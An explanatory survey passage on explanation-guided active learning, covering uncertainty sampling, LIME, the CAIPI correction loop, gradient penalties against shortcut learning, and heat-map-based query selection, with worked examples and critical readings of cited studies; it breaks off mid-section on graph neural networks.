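# Explanation-Guided Active Learning and Whether Local Explanations Misrepresent Model Quality

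## What are active learning and local explanations?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model helps to choose its own training data. Most models that sort things into categories learn from examples that people have already labelled, and labels can be expensive when they require a radiologist or a trained linguist. An active learning system starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one, and picks the examples whose labels seem likely to improve the model most. Each example it picks is called a query, and the person who labels it is called the supervisor.

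In plain active learning, the supervisor sees only the query. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed also showing the model's prediction and a short explanation of what it is based on. This approach, called explanatory active learning, should help the supervisor decide whether to trust the model. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, argued that it can backfire. If the queries come mainly from regions the model already handles well, the supervisor sees good predictions backed by good reasons and may conclude that the model works everywhere.

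### A classifier and its mistakes

Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts written reports of head scans into "routine", "follow-up" and "urgent", so that nobody overlooks a bleed. Wataya, Miura and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of active learning algorithms in classifying head computed tomography reports*, did this with 3,728 reports from Osaka University Hospital, using five categories instead of the three in this example.

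Such software is a classifier, a function $f$ that takes a report $x$ and returns a label. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) calls a classifier a black box if an observer does not know its internals, or knows them but cannot interpret them. For example, a hospital that rents the software from a vendor does not know its internals, and an engineer looking at the millions of weights in a neural network usually cannot interpret them.

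The classifier's true error is the probability that it gives the wrong label to a case drawn at random from those it will face:

$$R(f) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\,[\,f(x) \neq y(x)\,]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of future reports and $y(x)$ is the correct label. If a missed bleed is worse than a false alarm, one assigns a loss to each kind of mistake and takes the expected loss over $P$ instead; the formula above is the case where every mistake has a loss of 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, point out that the learner cannot compute the expected loss, because it has access to neither $P$ nor the correct labels. It can compute its training error, the share of its labelled examples that it gets wrong, but this may be far from the expected loss. Their example is a predictor that memorises its training set, which makes no errors there but is wrong half the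 time on new cases.

Many classifiers also return a confidence score between 0 and 1, usually the probability they assign to their top label. This score can be wrong. In *Beyond uncertainty in modern active learning for trustworthy AI*, Horchani (2026) warns that in deep networks it may be noisy or miscalibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time.

A high-confidence mistake is a wrong label whose confidence score lies above a threshold set by the system's designer. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use the older name "unknown unknowns", and reserve "known unknowns" for errors made with low confidence. Their example is a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes, so the model may learn only colour and then label a white dog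 as a cat with high confidence. These mistakes tend to cluster because a gap in the training data affects a whole group of cases. In the hospital, the gap might be a rare phrase such as "hyperdense basilar artery", which can mean a clot in a vessel feeding the brainstem. If no labelled report contains it, the classifier could label every such report "routine" with 0.97 confidence.

### Precision, recall and F1

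A single error rate can hide failure on a rare category. In the Osaka data only 6.4% of reports belonged to the most serious one. Take 1,000 test reports, 60 of them urgent, and a classifier with these (invented) results:

| | Model's label: urgent | Model's label: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly urgent** | 30 | 30 |
| **Truly not urgent** | 10 | 930 |

It gets 960 of 1,000 right, an accuracy of 96%, and misses half the emergencies. Precision is the share of its "urgent" labels that are correct, $30/40 = 0.75$. Recall is the share of truly urgent reports that it catches, $30/60 = 0.50$. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

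$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.50}{0.75 + 0.50} = 0.60$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so high precision cannot make up for very poor recall. The formula also leaves out the 930 easy cases. A classifier that never labeled a case "urgent" would have an accuracy of 94% and an F1 of zero. F1 therefore suits lopsided data such as the test set of Popordanoska and colleagues, in which one class outnumbers the other by almost ten to one. With several categories, researchers often average the F1 scores for each category to get the "macro" F1.

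### The active learning loop

The most common set-up is pool-based. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes a cycle that runs as follows:

1. The supervisor labels a few examples. These form the labelled set, and everything else stays in the unlabelled pool.
2. The system trains the classifier on the labelled set.
3. It scores every example in the pool for how informative its label would be, and the top scorer becomes the query.
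4. The supervisor labels the query, which moves from the pool to the labelled set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the labelling budget runs out or the classifier is good enough.

The pool in the Osaka study held 2,385 reports. The first 25 were chosen at random, and after that the system picked 25 at a time and retrained after each batch.

Everything turns on the scoring rule in step 3. The simplest and most widely used family is uncertainty sampling, which picks the example whose label the model is least sure of. In its "least confidence" form, with $\hat{y}$ standing for the most probable label of $x$, the query is

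$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in \text{pool}} \; \bigl[\,1 - P(\hat{y} \mid x)\,\bigr]$$

Here are three reports with made-up probabilities. The last column shows the "ratio of confidence", a second rule from the same family, which divides the second-highest probability by the highest.

| Report | Routine | Follow-up | Urgent | Least confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
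| B | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Least confidence selects report C, where the top probability is lowest. The ratio rule selects report B, where "routine" and "urgent" are nearly tied. With only two categories, both rules choose the same example, the one whose probability is closest to 0.5. Some classifiers, such as support vector machines, draw a boundary between the classes without producing probabilities. For those, the usual query is the example nearest the boundary.

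Neither rule would choose report A. The formulas don't use the correct label, so A's score is still 0.10 even if A is urgent.

On a fresh random sample, a classifier's error rate equals its true error on average. Queries in active learning are not a random sample, as Settles notes, so the error rate on them may differ from the true error even on average.

### How many labels it saves

The benefit of choosing queries is easiest to see in one dimension. If urgency depended only on the width of a bleed, with every report above some unknown cut-off being urgent, the supervisor could sort 1,000 unlabelled reports by width and label the middle one. If it is urgent, so is everything wider, and the search continues among the narrower bleeds. Ten labels are enough to find the cut-off. Random labelling mostly picks reports far from the cut-off, whose labels one could have inferred. In general, to get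 the error below $\varepsilon$, random labelling needs a number of labels that grows like $1/\varepsilon$, while the search needs a number that grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Uncertainty sampling behaves much like this search, because the least certain report is the one nearest the current guess at the cut-off.

Settles calls this a toy problem, with one dimension and no noise. For linear classifiers in more dimensions, active learning saves no labels in the worst case. His practical examples show smaller gains. After 30 labels, a classifier separating baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81% accuracy with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random labels. In Osaka, reaching 83% accuracy took 660 random labels on average, 465 with least confidence and about 393 with the ratio rule. Using all 2,385 labels gave 85%. Uncertainty sampling also added reports from the two rare, serious categories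 to the labelled set earlier.

Gains can be much smaller than that. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) compared uncertainty sampling with random choice on three public data sets, with 100 runs on each. Uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points over the range from 20 to 120 labels. On the breast cancer data, the advantage peaked at 2.5 points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.3 by 400. On a set of telescope data, uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy but worsened average precision, which measures how well a model ranks true positives above the rest.

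Uncertainty sampling sometimes performs worse than the alternatives. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) reports simulations for a deployed tool that sorts CVs for a committee, in which uncertainty sampling came last of four strategies. Across budgets from 12 to 120 labels, it had the committee label exactly one top-tier CV, and 82% of the CVs it selected were irrelevant. Its one merit was that it never dropped a relevant CV, whereas random labelling dropped 3 to 4% of them.

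Benchmarks have not settled whether active learning reliably beats random choice. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, ran about 4.6 million combinations of data sets, models and settings because earlier comparisons contradicted one another: some favoured uncertainty sampling, while others found no strategy that consistently beat random choice. They also describe active learning as still rarely used in practice. Language-technology researchers surveyed for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) expect it to stay relevant alongside large language models. However, uncertain savings remain one of their main obstacles, as in a similar survey more than 15 years earlier. These results probably mean that uncertainty sampling often saves labels, mostly early on, but that a team cannot know in advance whether it will do so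 on their data.

### Local explanations

A local explanation is meant to show the supervisor why the model made a particular prediction, which a label and a confidence score don't do. It is usually a list or map of the input features that mattered. Teso and Kersting used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME requires only the ability to run the classifier on new inputs, not access to its internals. It is based on the idea that even a very complicated function may look roughly like a straight line close to a single point.

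For a text classifier, LIME first makes many copies of the document with random words deleted, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then gives each copy a weight, higher the closer the copy is to the original. Finally it fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of words, using at most $K$ words so that a person can read the result. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

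$$\arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

In this formula, $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the label under study, given the altered copy $z$, and $z'$ represents that copy as a string with a one for each word kept and a zero for each word deleted. The closeness weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the size of the local neighbourhood. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. For text, it is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ words and zero otherwise.

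A two-word example shows what comes out. Say a report contains the words "haemorrhage" and "portable", and the classifier gives "urgent" a probability of 0.92. Without "haemorrhage" the figure drops to 0.32, without "portable" to 0.67, and without either to 0.07. The linear model

$$g = 0.07 + 0.60 \times \text{haemorrhage} + 0.25 \times \text{portable}$$

reproduces all four numbers. (With thousands of copies and dozens of words no line fits exactly, and the closeness weights decide which misfits matter most.) The first weight makes sense. The second should worry a doctor, since "portable" only means that staff brought the scanner to the bedside, as they do for very sick patients. The supervisor can now object to the reason even though the label is right, and explanatory active learning lets them correct it.

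Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The test score did not reveal the problem because the test data had the same pattern.

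A local explanation accounts for a black-box model's prediction on one input and holds only for inputs close to that one. A global explanation is a simple model, such as a short set of rules, that approximates the black-box model over all inputs.

When someone judges a whole classifier from local explanations, their judgement therefore depends heavily on which examples they see. To address this, Ribeiro and colleagues added a second procedure, SP-LIME, which picks a small, varied set of predictions meant to represent the whole model. In explanatory active learning, the query rule instead picks examples whose labels should improve the model.

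## What happens when a learner explains the questions it asks?

In explanatory active learning, the supervisor can correct the model's reasons as well as its labels. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, set out an algorithm for this called CAIPI, which they had first circulated in 2018. (The name is short for caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because the algorithm uses LIME.)

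*Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) describes two promised benefits of these methods, understanding and control. Understanding means that supervisors who see the model's reasons can better judge how it works and where it fails. Control means that correcting those reasons gives them a better model than labels alone would. Both ideas were already present in EluciDebug, a 2015 program for sorting email that showed people which words it relied on and let them adjust each word's weight. EluciDebug's users chose which emails to give feedback on, whereas in CAIPI the model chooses.

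### The CAIPI loop

Each round of CAIPI has six steps:

1. The query rule picks an example from the unlabelled pool.
2. The classifier predicts its label.
3. LIME produces an explanation of that prediction.
4. The supervisor looks at the example, the prediction and the explanation, and returns the correct label and, if necessary, a correction of the explanation.
5. The system turns the correction into new training examples.
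6. It adds these and the query to the labelled set and retrains the classifier.

The loop works with any reasonable query rule, classifier and local explanation method. What the supervisor does in step 4 depends on which of three cases has come up. In the hospital example, they look like this:

- **Right for the right reasons.** The classifier labels a report "urgent", which is correct, and the explanation highlights "haemorrhage". The supervisor has nothing to correct.
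- **Wrong.** The classifier labels an urgent report "routine". The supervisor gives the correct label, as in plain active learning. Teso and Kersting assume that the explanation must be wrong too, but don't ask the supervisor to correct it.
- **Right for the wrong reasons.** The label "urgent" is correct, but the explanation highlights "portable". The supervisor marks that word as irrelevant.

In plain active learning, a correct prediction that rests on "portable" looks the same as one that rests on "haemorrhage", because the supervisor only returns a label and the label is "urgent" either way. The explanation correction supplies the missing information. Formally, it is the set

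$$C = \{\, j : |w_j| > 0 \text{ and the supervisor believes feature } j \text{ is irrelevant} \,\}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in LIME's linear model. The supervisor only has to recognise a bad reason, and doesn't have to know what all the good ones are.

Ignoring the explanation when the prediction is wrong discards some information. In *Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings*, Gramelt, Höfer and Schmid (2024) adapted CAIPI to inspect welding seams, and in their version the supervisor corrects the explanation in this case too. The system then shows the supervisor the most similar image with the same label and the most similar one with a different label. They hope this will help catch a whole pattern of errors at once.

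After only a few labels, the classifier is poor and its explanations may be arbitrary, which could confuse the supervisor. Teso and Kersting therefore suggest waiting a number of rounds before showing explanations.

### One correction worked by hand

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures of clothes into shirts and trousers. By accident, every shirt in the training set has a bright patch in one corner and every pair of trousers has a dark one. The patch's brightness is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to it elsewhere.

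Describe each picture by two numbers. "Shape" is +1 for a shirt and −1 for trousers, and "patch" is +2 if bright and −2 if dark. The classifier computes

$$\text{score} = w_s \times \text{shape} + w_p \times \text{patch}$$

and answers "shirt" if the score is positive. Like a linear support vector machine, it uses the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that give every training shirt a score of at least 1 and every pair of trousers a score of at most −1. These are $w_s = 0.2$ and $w_p = 0.4$. The patch gets the larger weight because its values are larger, so a small weight on it goes further.

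Now the system queries a shirt. Its score is $0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0$, so the prediction is right, but the patch contributes four fifths of the score. The supervisor marks the patch as irrelevant. CAIPI then copies the picture, gives the copy a random patch and keeps the label "shirt". Say the random patch is dark. The classifier gives this copy a score of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ and calls it trousers, which contradicts its label. When the system retrains, the weights have to satisfy two conditions:

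$$w_s + 2w_p \geq 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_s - 2w_p \geq 1$$

The smallest weights that do so are $w_s = 1$ and $w_p = 0$.

| Picture | Shape | Patch | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shirt | +1 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Copy labelled "shirt" | +1 | −2 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Trousers | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Teso and Kersting give the general reason, which is that the original and its copy differ only in the patch. If both have a score of exactly 1, subtracting one equation from the other leaves $4w_p = 0$, so the patch can't have any weight. If the random patch had come out bright again, the copy would have repeated the original and changed nothing, which is a reason to make several copies. Making $c$ copies per marked feature adds $c \times |C|$ examples to the labelled set. In a neural network, the copies don't force the patch's influence to zero, but relying on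 the patch now causes errors in training.

### Penalising the wrong reason directly

An older method leaves the training pictures alone and changes the quantity that training minimises. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input, which measures how much the output would change if a given feature changed slightly. They minimise

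$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{weights}}$$

The three terms are for right answers, right reasons and small weights:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{answers}} &= -\sum_{n} \log p_n(y_n) \\
L_{\text{reasons}} &= \sum_{(n,d) \in M} \Bigl( \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_{k} \log p_n(k) \Bigr)^2 \\
L_{\text{weights}} &= \sum_i \theta_i^2
\end{aligned}$$

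Here $n$ indexes the examples, $k$ the classes and $d$ the input features. The model gives class $k$ the probability $p_n(k)$ for example $n$, whose correct class is $y_n$. The model's weights are $\theta_i$. The set $M$ contains the pair $(n,d)$ if someone has marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant. The "right reasons" term is large when the output depends heavily on marked features, and zero when nobody has marked anything. In the shirt example, this term would grow with the square of $w_p$, so training would shrink that weight without any copies.

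The penalty works only for models that have gradients, such as neural networks, whereas CAIPI's copies work for any classifier. The penalty needs fresh explanations throughout training, but gradient explanations are fast to compute. On small pictures of handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues computed one in 0.000045 seconds, compared with 1.54 seconds for LIME.

The strength of the penalty, $\lambda_1$, is hard to choose by the usual method of keeping whichever value gives the highest accuracy on held-out data, because that data may contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are of similar size.

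The researchers tested the method on the digit pictures, placing a grey square in a random corner of each. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. A network trained without the squares had a test accuracy of 96%. A network trained with them had a training accuracy of 99.6% but a test accuracy of 55%. When the researchers marked the square in every training picture and applied the penalty, test accuracy rose to match that of the network trained without squares.

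### How well CAIPI did in its own tests

Teso and Kersting ran a similar test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothes in ten classes. They again put a patch in a random corner, whose shade depended on the label in training but was random in testing. They then added one, three or five copies of each training picture with the patch randomised, and compared the results with those of the gradient penalty.

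| | No corrections | 1 copy | 3 copies | 5 copies | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97.8% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| Test accuracy | 48.2% | 82.1% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

One copy per picture removed most of the damage. Training accuracy also fell, so anyone who judged the models on data that still contained the patch would have chosen the worse model.

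This is good evidence that corrections can remove a shortcut, but it isn't a test of active learning, because the model chose no queries and every training picture received a correction. A real supervisor would correct a few dozen or a few hundred queries, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

Two other tests did use queries. In one, tiny coloured pictures obeyed either both of two rules or neither, so labels alone could not show which rule was intended. Corrections pointed towards one rule or the other. They had little effect on a support vector machine that spreads its weight over many features, but clearly steered one that tends to use few. Corrections therefore help only if the model can learn the right concept.

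The other test used the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, with headers and footers removed. Teso and Kersting trained a logistic regression classifier and chose its queries by uncertainty sampling. A feature selection algorithm picked about a fifth of the words as truly relevant, and the corrections flagged any other word that LIME highlighted. With corrections, the explanations agreed better with the list of relevant words, both on the queries and on the test set. This doesn't by itself mean that the classifier labelled more posts correctly.

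In all of these tests, a program rather than a person supplied the labels and corrections. Teso and Kersting assumed that both were always correct and that each correction covered every wrongly highlighted feature. They acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, and suggest giving the copies less weight in that case.

### The plant-disease study

In the best-known application, the network learned a shortcut that the researchers had not planted. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, took 2,410 images of small discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. They used a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than the three in an ordinary colour photograph. A neural network told healthy from infected discs with a balanced accuracy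 of 99%. This accuracy was suspicious because only about half of the infected discs had visible symptoms.

The researchers used Grad-CAM to draw heat maps of the image regions that drove the network's answers. For infected discs, the heat maps highlighted the agar, the nutrient jelly on which the discs lay, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected discs did reflect light differently from the agar under healthy ones. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for the network's answer. The team marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network with a version of the gradient penalty. They applied the penalty to the last convolutional layer, from which Grad-CAM makes its heat maps, instead of to the raw pixels.

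They had no test images free of the shortcut, so they made some by replacing the background in two ways.

| Test images | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, a balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. The corrected network scores four points lower than the uncorrected one on the original images, but much higher once the agar is no longer informative. Its accuracy still drops from 95% to 87% or 82% when the background changes, perhaps because it continued to use the background a little, or perhaps because the edited images were unlike those in its training set.

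The same method did not fully work on ordinary colour versions of the images. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000 but could not make the network trained on these images ignore the background, probably because healthy and infected leaves are harder to tell apart at the three wavelengths the images contain.

A human expert took part in this study, but the interaction was largely simulated. The biologist made one decision, which the team applied to every image as a mask, and nobody answered queries one by one. Schramowski and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength by looking at the heat maps, which the penalty acts on directly. The accuracy on edited backgrounds is therefore stronger evidence than the improved heat maps.

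### Comparing the correction methods

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods, including CAIPI's copies and the gradient penalty. On clothing pictures with decoy patches, an uncorrected network had a test accuracy of 58%. The gradient penalty raised accuracy to 89%, matching a network trained without decoys, and the copies raised it to 88%. A method that rewards attention to the right features but does not penalise attention to the wrong ones left accuracy at 58%.

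The copies needed considerably more corrections than the gradient penalty, which worked with a few dozen. They also helped less when the supervisor marked only part of the patch, because every copy still contained the rest of it. On the clothing pictures, the copies improved accuracy by 29 points with complete corrections but only 3 with incomplete ones, while the gradient penalty improved it by 31 and 24. One of the other methods improved accuracy on the digit pictures almost as much with arbitrary corrections as with correct ones, which makes it doubtful that it used the feedback at all.

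The choice of explanation method also affects what the supervisor sees. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly explanations highlighted the decoy patch. On the clothing pictures, the gradient penalty reduced this score from 25% to 0% in gradient explanations, the kind it optimises, but only from 58% to 27% in LIME explanations of the same networks. A supervisor who saw only the gradient explanations would conclude that the patch no longer mattered, even though LIME still highlighted it.

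On photographs of skin lesions, none of the six methods improved accuracy, though they did reduce how much the explanations highlighted a known shortcut, coloured patches stuck to the skin. After the team penalised reliance on those patches, the heat maps revealed another shortcut, the dark corners of some photographs. Penalising one shortcut therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will start using relevant features.

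*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) penalises reliance on irrelevant features throughout a neighbourhood around each training example, not only at the example itself, to make the penalty harder to satisfy superficially. Accuracy was 6% higher on average than with the best earlier methods, and the method could handle shortcuts with only 20% of the training examples annotated.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) report the least encouraging results, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square, a background correlated with the label, and a colour cast over the whole picture. They then compared methods that constrain the explanation with methods that change the training pictures, for example by adding copies with everything but the object masked. Changing the pictures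 improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average once the shortcut stopped working. Constraining the explanations improved it by at most 1.6 points, though it raised the share of the explanation that fell on the object by up to 14 points. Neither approach reliably made the explanations more faithful, meaning more accurate as descriptions of what the model computes.

A penalty on explanations can make them look much better while changing the model only a little. The near-complete recoveries of 2017 and 2019 came from small networks and simple images, and may not carry over to larger networks and busier images. Changing the training data, as CAIPI does, looks safer when the shortcut can be separated from the object. Changing the data helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the object.

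### Who gives the corrections, and on which examples

Researchers simulate feedback for practical reasons. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that human teachers become impractical when an experiment needs feedback on thousands of images or must be exactly repeatable. Participants in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) did give high-quality feedback on explanations in an image task, and the order in which they saw the model's errors made little difference.

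A simulated supervisor can test whether explanations help people control the model, but not whether they help people understand it, because a program that looks up the correct answer forms no opinion of the model. Teso and Kersting's evidence on understanding was a questionnaire with 17 students.

The choice of queries also affects how well corrections work. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, applied CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two to 1,830 photographs of people, using outlines of the people in place of human feedback. For correction, they chose either pictures the network was uncertain about or pictures it had classified correctly with over 90% confidence. To test whether the network based its classification on the person, they measured the overlap between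 its heat map and the outline on a scale from 0 to 1.

Without corrections, the overlap was 0.32 and accuracy 74.6%. CAIPI with five copies of each confident picture raised the overlap to 0.50, but accuracy fell to 66.1%. With five copies of each uncertain picture, the overlap dropped to 0.23. Single copies of uncertain pictures gave the best accuracy, 75.4%, but that is a gain of only about two pictures in a test set of 257. The combined method did best overall. With single copies of confident pictures, one version reached an overlap of 0.46 and kept accuracy at 74.9%. The corrections that raised the overlap most therefore came from pictures that uncertainty sampling would not have selected.

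## Can explanations decide which examples to label?

Using explanations to help choose queries is one way to reach examples that uncertainty sampling skips. CAIPI chooses each query using only the model's predictions, and LIME explains it afterwards. The methods below use explanations to make the choice, mostly in the hope of catching cases where the model is confident for a bad reason.

Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, show how a shortcut leads uncertainty sampling to miss such cases. They trained a support vector machine on simulated data with one true cause and one shortcut. Its decision boundary was tilted, so the classifier was confident but wrong in large regions. Uncertainty sampling instead picked points near the boundary that the classifier already got right.

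### Comparing heat maps with experts' outlines

Wang, Uddin and Santosh (2026), in *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis*, look for medical images in which the model attends to the wrong place. They use collections in which experts have already marked the diseased region of each image, either with an exact outline or with a box. Such a marking is called a mask. For every image in the pool, the system draws a Grad-CAM heat map for the predicted class and computes

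$$\text{Score}(x) = \lambda\, H(x) + (1-\lambda)\, D(x)$$

The first part is the entropy of the prediction, $H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. It is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The second part is the mismatch between the heat map $G$ and the mask $M$:

$$D(x) = 1 - \frac{2\,|G \cap M|}{|G| + |M|}$$

This is 0 if the two coincide and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The images with the highest scores become the queries.

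Take two images with three possible diagnoses, and suppose that each heat map and each mask covers 100 pixels. (The numbers are invented, and the entropies use natural logarithms.)

| | Image A: uncertain | Image B: confident, wrong region |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Entropy $H$ | 1.08 | 0.11 |
| Pixels shared by heat map and mask | 80 | 5 |
| Mismatch $D$ | 0.20 | 0.95 |
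| Score with $\lambda = 1$ (entropy only) | 1.08 | 0.11 |
| Score with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Score with $\lambda = 0$ (mismatch only) | 0.20 | 0.95 |

With entropy alone, image B would rank near the bottom of the list. With equal weights, it scores slightly below image A, and it overtakes A only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.44. A fully confident prediction can score at most 0.5 with equal weights, while a three-way tie gets 0.55 from its entropy alone. So the combined score makes confident images easier to select but still favours uncertain ones.

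Wang and colleagues tested the score on brain tumour scans and two sets of chest X-rays, one of them from COVID-19 patients. They started with 200 random images and added 120 in each of four rounds, for a total of 680. They also tried each half of the score separately on two of the data sets.

| Query rule | Accuracy, brain scans | Accuracy, chest X-rays | Overlap of heat map and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
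| Random | 58.0% | 45.5% | 0.41 |
| Entropy only | 72.3% | 48.4% | 0.46 |
| Mismatch only | 71.6% | 49.7% | 0.59 |
| Both | 76.9% | 52.4% | 0.61 |

On the COVID-19 images, the combined score reached 52.7%, compared with 38.3% for random choice.

The paper mainly compares its method with random choice, but on the brain scans entropy alone gives about 14 of the 19 points gained. Adding the mismatch term contributes another 4.6 points on the brain scans and 4.0 on the chest X-rays. Over five runs on the brain scans, accuracy with the combined score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the paper tested significance only against random choice. The 76.9% is also the best result from a search over values of $\lambda$, so it is probably slightly inflated. The mismatch term therefore seems to improve accuracy somewhat, but the evidence is weak. Its effect on which parts of the image the model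 uses is clearer, since overlap rises from 0.46 to 0.61.

The classifier compares each new image with the average of a few labelled examples per class, and the gains also depended on how many examples it used. The results above used five per class. With one, accuracy on the brain scans was 31%, worse than the 45% the model had before any queries.

### Who draws the outlines?

The system cannot compute the mismatch for an image that nobody has outlined, so it needs masks for the whole unlabelled pool. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say the method is meant for picking training images from collections that experts have already annotated. They still present the method as greatly reducing annotation work.

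That claim is hard to accept for a hospital starting with raw scans. Outlining a lesion usually takes longer than naming it, and experts would have to outline the lesions in every scan in the pool before the system could choose 680 scans. For the brain scans, the masks probably also reveal the labels, because they mark the kinds of tissue in the tumour and the classes describe which kind dominates. The method reduces the number of images needed for training, which is useful when masks already exist, but it doesn't reduce the work of drawing them.

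*Learning to Select Like Humans* (Uddin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, uses the same score and states explicitly that masks must be available for the whole pool. It describes a confident prediction with a misplaced heat map as the clinically critical case, which uncertainty sampling cannot detect. With 570 labels (150 random images plus seven rounds of 60), accuracy on the brain scans was 77.2%, against 58.0% for random selection. The results table has no row for entropy alone.

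The follow-up should not count as a replication. Its accuracies on both sets of X-rays match those of the earlier paper to two decimal places, although the budget and the number of rounds differ. The accuracies of the starting models also match, although these models had 150 training images in one paper and 200 in the other.

The follow-up's example of the critical case doesn't fit its formula either. Uddin and colleagues show an X-ray with a score of 1.019 and describe the model's prediction as confident. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mismatch can contribute at most 0.5, so the entropy must be at least 1.04. The maximum entropy for three classes is 1.10 with natural logarithms, so no class can have had a probability much above 50%. If they used base-2 logarithms, the limit is about 76%. The image evidently got its high score largely because the model was unsure.

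*Interpretability-Driven Sample Selection Using Self Supervised Learning For Disease Classification And Segmentation* (Mahapatra, 2021) had already used explanations to select images. It ranked chest X-rays by features of the model's heat maps, without any expert masks. The simplest version measured how sharply peaked the distribution of heat-map values was. The best version trained a second network to recognise informative images from their heat maps. This spares experts from drawing masks, but it also removes the only outside check on whether the model relies on the right part of the image.

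### Spending a budget of corrections on graphs

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, use explanations to decide where to spend an expert's time. A graph neural network classifies graphs, which are sets of linked points called nodes. In a graph of a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the links are bonds. In their set-up, every training graph already has a label, and the budget is spent on explanation corrections, in which an expert marks the nodes that the network should rely on. Training then penalises reliance on the other nodes, using a variant of the gradient penalty.

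The model's explanation is the gradient of its output at each node, rescaled into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. For a graph with $n$ nodes, the uncertainty of the explanation is

$$E = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

If four nodes have equal shares, $E = 1$. If one has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, $E = 0.12$.

Younesian and colleagues tried two opposite rules. One queries the graphs with the highest $E$, where the explanation is most uncertain, and the other queries those with the lowest $E$, where it is most certain. The second rule is based on the observation that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so a network that has learned a shortcut may put nearly all its weight on a few wrong nodes.

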